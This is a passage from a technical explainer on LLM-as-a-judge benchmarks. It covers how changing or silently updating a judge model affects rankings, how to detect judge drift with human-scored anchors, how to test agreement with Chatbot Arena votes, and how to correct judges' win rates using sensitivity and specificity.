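| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| LLMBar, deliberately misleading pairs | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM, general pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax M2.7) |

Among the Qwen judges, only the step from 1.7B to 4B produced a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and only on Arena votes and LLMBar. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. Larger models added less and sometimes did worse than smaller ones. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen judge was slightly less accurate than the smallest.

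Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine tests found a significant difference. If two judges give different verdicts on 15% of the Arena comparisons, a simple test with 1,997 comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 points. The results therefore don't prove the releases were equally good, because the study could easily have missed a smaller improvement, especially after correcting for 18 tests.

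Two equally accurate judges could still rank models differently, since one may favour long answers and the other short ones. Yang and colleagues didn't rank the evaluated models, so their results can't show how often this happens.

Biases varied greatly between the judges tested. Adding irrelevant padding to answers exposed a length bias of 0.547 in Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 in the MiniMax judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts and 12 to 15% of the MiniMax judges'. Because these tests used LLMBar, they don't show how much the biases affected agreement with Arena voters.

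A new judge can also change scores if it formats its verdicts in a way the software misreads. In a separate experiment, two judges debated before giving a final verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points after the first round. But the software counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A developer who changes judges should keep the raw responses and count the unreadable verdicts.

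### Has the judge changed, or the model it grades?

A provider can also update a judge without announcing it. If an evaluated model's score then falls, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model became worse or the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a method for telling the two cases apart in products that a judge monitors continuously.

Before monitoring starts, people score a set of items, called anchors. As the judge grades new outputs, it also regrades a random anchor at regular intervals. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores suggests that the judge has changed.

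To check for changes constantly without raising many false alarms, the method places a series of imaginary bets that the gap has moved from its starting value. The betting account starts at 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the account ever reaches N is at most 1/N. With five rating criteria and two directions for each, Li runs ten accounts and raises an alarm when any reaches 100, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. In Li's simulations on chatbot answers, the common alternative of rerunning an ordinary significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

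A second monitor checks for a drop in the product's quality. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the method waits for a set number of further items and then attributes the alarm to the product. If the anchors also trigger an alarm before the wait ends, the method attributes it to the judge, because a changed judge makes the quality alarm unreliable.

Li tested the method on human-rated chatbot answers and summaries. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed it to the product. But the new judge was generally more lenient, and the quality monitor detects only falling scores, so this was an easy test of distinguishing a judge change from a product change.

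A stricter judge prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores. With a wait of 300 items, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries (the abstract gives 240, but the results table has two sets of 60). The product had also become worse in half of these runs. The method counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs too, so a developer would still have to check the product after dealing with the judge.

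The anchors must also reveal a change in the judge quickly enough. Li tested the method on chatbot answers with an artificial drop in the judge's scores. With 50 anchors and one regraded after every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and one regraded after every five items, it made no such mistakes.

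#### Checking a benchmark for a silent update

A benchmark has an advantage over a live product because developers can save the evaluated models' answers and have the judge grade them again. If the scores change by more than they normally do between repeated runs, the evaluated models can't be the cause.

This check matters for Arena-Hard-Auto because its software keeps existing verdicts and requests only missing ones. If a provider changed the judge without renaming it, older models would keep scores from the old judge while new models got scores from the new one. Using a dated version of the judge, such as gpt-4-1106-preview, reduces the risk. Zhang and Yang warn that a provider can still change how it runs a dated version, so developers fully control a judge only if they store its weights themselves.

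Li's method could miss the changes that matter most to a ranking, because it tracks the average gap across all anchors. Suppose a silent judge update adds five points to Claude models' answers and takes five from GPT models' answers. If half the anchors come from each family, the average gap stays the same and the method raises no alarm, although the Claude models have gained ten points on the GPT models. To detect this, a developer would have to track the gap separately for each model family.

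## How can agreement be re-established after a change of judge?

A developer who changes the judge can check whether the benchmark still agrees with Chatbot Arena by having the new judge grade the same stored answers, then comparing both judges' rankings with the same Arena ranking. The new judge should also agree with Arena voters when models from its own family are excluded, and when the comparison is limited to closely ranked models. Human votes can correct a biased judge's win rates, but this requires votes on every model, and only slightly fewer than evaluating the models with human votes alone.

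### Grading the stored answers again

Suppose a developer wants to replace GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 as the judge on the original Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 prompts and 20 models. Each step below rules out a different explanation for the result.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Keep the evaluated models' stored answers | The models' answers changed |
| Have the new judge grade them with the old judge's prompt, in both orders | A new prompt or form of verdict changed the result |
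| Compare both judges with one Arena ranking from a stated date | The Arena's ranking moved |
| Resample prompts and models together, with the same draw for both judges | The difference came from a lucky choice of prompts or models |
| Repeat without the judges' own families | Agreement depends on how the judges treat their own developers' models |
| Repeat on closely ranked models only | Easy pairs hide mistakes on hard ones |

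The grading itself is cheap. Han and Kim paid about $157 for some 60,000 judge responses in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Grading 20 models on 500 prompts takes 20,000 responses. Some benchmarks include software for regrading. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, has a script that lets a different judge score stored results and saves the new scores separately.

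The old judge should also grade a sample again, because its provider may have changed it and judges' results vary between runs. When Han and Kim had five judges grade 500 battles three times, the share of battles with the same result each time ranged from 81% for GPT-6 Luna to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The small compatibility test that Zhang and Yang propose can catch a broken judge before the full run, but it doesn't measure agreement with voters.

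Keeping the old prompt isolates the effect of changing the judge, but that prompt may suit the old judge better. The developer can try another prompt afterwards and report it as a separate configuration. The developer cannot always keep the settings identical, because providers offer different controls for temperature and reasoning.

### An interval for the difference in agreement

To find out how much of a difference in agreement is due to chance, the developer can use the same paired resampling as for the four judges of 2024, but draw 500 prompts as well as 20 models, both with replacement. For each draw, the developer recomputes both judges' rankings from their verdicts on the drawn models' answers to the drawn prompts, then compares each ranking with the Arena's. If a draw includes the same model twice, the calculation should skip comparing that model with itself.

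Resampling only the prompts would show how much agreement varies for these 20 models. Han and Kim resampled battles jointly for all judges and voters but kept the same nine models, so their intervals don't show what would happen with other models.

The developer should decide in advance how large a loss of agreement is acceptable. If the limit is a 0.05 drop in correlation, the new judge passes only if the whole interval for the change lies above −0.05. Suppose the new judge's correlation is 0.02 lower than the old one's, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.05. The new judge fails even though the interval includes zero, because the true loss could be as large as 0.09. With 20 models the interval may be too wide for any judge to pass, and adding models will usually help more than adding prompts.

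### Leaving out the judge's own family

If voters rank OpenAI's models first, a judge that favours OpenAI will agree with them because of its bias. It will also favour OpenAI's next model, whether or not voters like it. Removing OpenAI's models from both judges' rankings shows how well each judge orders the rest. If the two judges come from different companies, the developer should remove both companies' models from both rankings.

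Excluding battles that involve a judge's own provider can leave little data. In Han and Kim's sample, it would have removed 31 to 63% of battles. They kept the battles and compared each judge's lift for its own provider's models with its average lift for the others. Flash-Lite favoured its own provider by 19 points and Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own by 17, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went against its own by 14. Like the lifts for each developer, these gaps may partly reflect how decisive the judges are. Excluding a judge's own provider also can't reveal a preference for another provider's models, such as Luna's for Anthropic's.

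### Why the full list of models can hide a failure

Suppose the 20 models form ten pairs of near-equals, with wide gaps between the pairs, and voters can barely tell the two models in each pair apart. A new judge ranks the pairs in the right order but reverses the two models within each pair. Every model moves by one place, so the judge's Spearman correlation with the Arena is 1 − 120/7,980, or 0.985, and Kendall's tau is 0.89. The judge would pass almost any test on the full list, but a developer who used it to choose between the two models in a pair would pick the wrong one every time.

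The test on close models should use pairs whose Arena scores are close but still confidently separated. A maximum gap of 40 Arena points would be reasonable, since Gao and colleagues found that agreement had already fallen sharply at about that gap. The test also needs many pairs. If a judge orders 16 of 20 close pairs correctly, the 95% interval is roughly 62% to 98%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the pairs share models.

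High agreement on single verdicts can't replace this test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two models are therefore certain to keep their order only if their scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). The required gap is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement and still 2 points at 99%.

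They also prove that a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and marks a model's answer as correct if it matches the judge's own. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, while model B gets them right and 15 more. A matches the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. B matches on the 80 and on only five others, so it scores 85. B answers ten more questions correctly than A but scores ten points lower, because each extra correct answer contradicts the judge. The example concerns correctness, but an Arena judge could make the same kind of error if voters reward something it doesn't recognise.

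### Choosing between two judges with few human labels

A developer who can afford only a few hundred new human labels should use many of them on answers where the two judges disagree, because a label counts equally for or against both judges when they give the same verdict.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, took this approach. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 3,000 stored responses that DeepSeek had already judged, and the two models agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements without seeing the verdicts, and sided with DeepSeek in about three in five disagreements. With the two groups weighted by their share of the 3,000 responses, the human labels matched DeepSeek's verdicts on 91.4% of responses and Claude's on 90.0%.

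One person assigned these labels, which record whether an answer was acceptable, not which of two answers people preferred. The method also identifies the judge whose individual verdicts are more accurate, which may not be the judge that ranks models better.

### Correcting the win rates

Human votes can also correct a judge's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening that adjusts for two kinds of error. For an Arena-style comparison, sensitivity is how often the judge picks a model when voters prefer it. Specificity is how often the judge picks the opponent when voters prefer the opponent. The judge's observed win rate for the model is then

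observed = true win rate × sensitivity + (1 − true win rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true win rate gives the correction:

corrected win rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed win rate is 0.60, sensitivity is 0.75 and specificity is 0.70, the corrected win rate is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. The judge understated the model's lead because it turned more of the model's wins into losses than losses into wins. The developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of battles that have both human votes and judge verdicts.

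The formula covers verdicts with two outcomes. Lee and colleagues extend it to more categories, but using it on Arena-Hard-Auto's five-point scale would require a separate error rate for every combination of human and judge verdict, and so many more labels.

#### The test on Arena votes

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Arena battles involving six early models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The models' win rates among voters were 85.0% for GPT-4, 78.6% for Claude-v1, 62.1% for Vicuna-13B, 35.8% for Alpaca-13B, 30.0% for FastChat-T5-3B and 20.9% for LLaMA-13B. The team split the battles at random 100 times, using 10% for calibration and 90% for testing. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the voters' win rate in 95 to 99% of splits.

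The intervals extended about 9 to 13 points on either side. Alpaca leads FastChat-T5 by only six points, so a correction this imprecise can't reliably rank the two.

An appendix repeats the test with three other judges and checks how often the resulting ranking matches the voters' order exactly.

| Judge | Exact order, raw | Exact order, corrected | Tau, raw | Tau, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
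| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% | 0.867 | 0.891 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% | 0.876 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% | 0.981 | 0.915 |
| GPT-4.1, 40% of battles for calibration | 61% | 75% | 0.948 | 0.967 |

With six models, one reversed pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.867, so Gemini's raw verdicts must have reversed exactly one pair in every split. The correction fixed the order in 37% of splits. In the others, it left an average of 1.3 reversed pairs, so it sometimes made the ranking worse.

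GPT-4.1's raw verdicts gave the right order in most splits, and the correction made its ranking worse because the error rates estimated from the small calibration set were noisy. With 40% of the battles used for calibration, the correction beat the raw verdicts on the remaining 60%, but its 75% was below the 86% that raw verdicts achieved on the larger test set. A developer should first check whether the new judge's raw ranking needs correcting.

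### One error rate for all models fails when the judge has favourites

Estimating one sensitivity and one specificity for the judge and applying them to every model would be cheaper. But the corrected gap between two models would then be

corrected gap = observed gap / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every model, the correction divides by the same positive number each time, so it doesn't change which model is ahead. It could change the order in Lee and colleagues' test only because the estimated error rates differed between models.

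A shared correction can also increase favouritism. Suppose voters choose two models in 50% of battles each, one from a rival and one from the judge's own developer.

| | Rival's model | Own developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Observed win rate | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Corrected with the rival's error rates | 50% | 72% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 50% |

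The shared correction turns a lead of ten points into one of 22, although voters like the two models equally.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure in practice, using an answer key instead of votes. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A different method that used labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap.

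Fiedler suggests treating a difference between models in sensitivity + specificity − 1 as a warning sign. This check can miss favouritism, because a judge that favours a model accepts more of both its deserved and undeserved wins, which raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. In the example above, the value is 0.45 for both models. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, which would reveal the favouritism.

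Other researchers correct for groups of models or model the bias directly. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats family preference as overconfidence about one group of answers and adjusts the judge's verdicts for many groups at once. On preference benchmarks, this made the judge more accurate and less biased. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds terms for a judge's biases to a Bradley-Terry model of MT-Bench verdicts, which changes models' scores substantially without new data. Only a comparison with votes can show whether such changes bring an Arena-style ranking closer to the voters' ranking.

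#### Where the votes can come from

After changing judges, the developer can run the new judge on battles that already have votes and use those votes to estimate the judge's error rates for each model, as Fiedler notes. A newly released model has no votes, so the developer needs to collect some before correcting its score.

The judge's error rates must also be the same on the benchmark as on the voted battles. Lee and colleagues show that their correction then works even if a model's true win rate differs between the two. But the error rates may differ on Arena-Hard-Auto, because its prompts are harder than ordinary Arena prompts and all its comparisons include the same baseline. Collecting votes on the benchmark's own answers would avoid this assumption.

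### How many votes a judge can save

A developer who collects votes for a correction could instead count them and ignore the judge. Dorner and colleagues calculate the most that a judge can add. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the voter's choice across battles, the judge can make each vote worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

votes. No unbiased method that combines a random sample of votes with the judge's verdicts can do better. In the worked case, with a true win rate of 0.67, ρ² is 0.19 and the limit is 1.23. A developer with 100 votes would get at most the precision of 123.

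Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

Counting mistakes shows why. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes when grading those answers. If it catches 80 of the wrong answers, it misses 20, so at least 80 of its mistakes must be correct answers that it rejects. However many wrong answers it catches, it rejects at least as many correct ones, so at most half of the answers it rejects are wrong. For a judge that rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones, ρ² can't exceed that share.

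On the Arena, a model's win rate takes the place of its accuracy, and the judge's rate of agreement with voters takes the place of the judge's accuracy. The limit of two therefore applies when the model's win rate is at least as high as the judge's agreement rate. For other models, the general formula can give an even lower limit. Haiku matched roughly 69% of votes overall. If a judge matches 69% whichever model the voter prefers, and the evaluated model wins half its battles, ρ² is 0.14 and 1,000 votes are worth at most about 1,170. Much of this limit comes from disagreement among voters, so it is a poor measure of how well the judge recognises correct answers.

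The paper's experiments match the theory. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, the saving stayed below a factor of two for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit rises if judging is easier than answering, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can raise it to four.

#### When counting votes is better than correcting the judge

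Lee and colleagues' correction can be less precise than the votes alone. The table shows the 95% margins for the worked case with 200 randomly chosen votes and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Count the votes | ±6.5 points |
| Best unbiased combination of votes and verdicts | ±5.9 points |
| Lee and colleagues' correction | ±13.6 points |

Under these conditions, the correction beats counting votes only if ρ² is above one half, the value at which Dorner and colleagues' limit reaches two. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need more than 85% on both. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges against this threshold using Arena battles with Alpaca-13B. None did better than human votes alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini reached the level where the correction helps.

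The correction is more useful when the votes come from a different mix of battles than the benchmark, because simply counting the votes would then estimate the wrong win rate. Uncorrected verdicts can settle a comparison faster than votes, as Haiku's did, but the developer still needs votes to check whether the result is correct.

### What a benchmark should publish

Other people can check a validity claim only if they can recompute it.

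| What to publish | What it allows others to check |
|---|---|
| Judge version, prompt, temperature, reasoning level and output limit | Whether the same judge still gives the same results |
| Raw verdicts in both orders, including refusals and unreadable ones | The scores, and whether missing verdicts affect some models more |
| Date and type of the Arena ranking | Whether the reference has moved or used style control |
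| Full list of evaluated models | How closely matched they are, and which belong to the judge's family |
| Agreement for each judge, with an interval, including the results without its own family and on close models | Whether the claim holds for the judge now in use |
| For corrected scores, the number of votes and both error rates for each model | Whether one model's error rates distort another's score |

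Han and Kim come close to this standard. They released their verdicts, fixed the Arena data to one revision, and listed each judge's settings. Such details can matter. Their first output limit of 300 tokens cut off some of the judges' responses, so they raised it before the main run. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused 76 of its 10,000 requests, while Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite refused none.

Anyone could calculate Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0's missing agreement figures for the judges GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 from the verdicts in LMArena's viewer, at least for the models that also have Arena scores.
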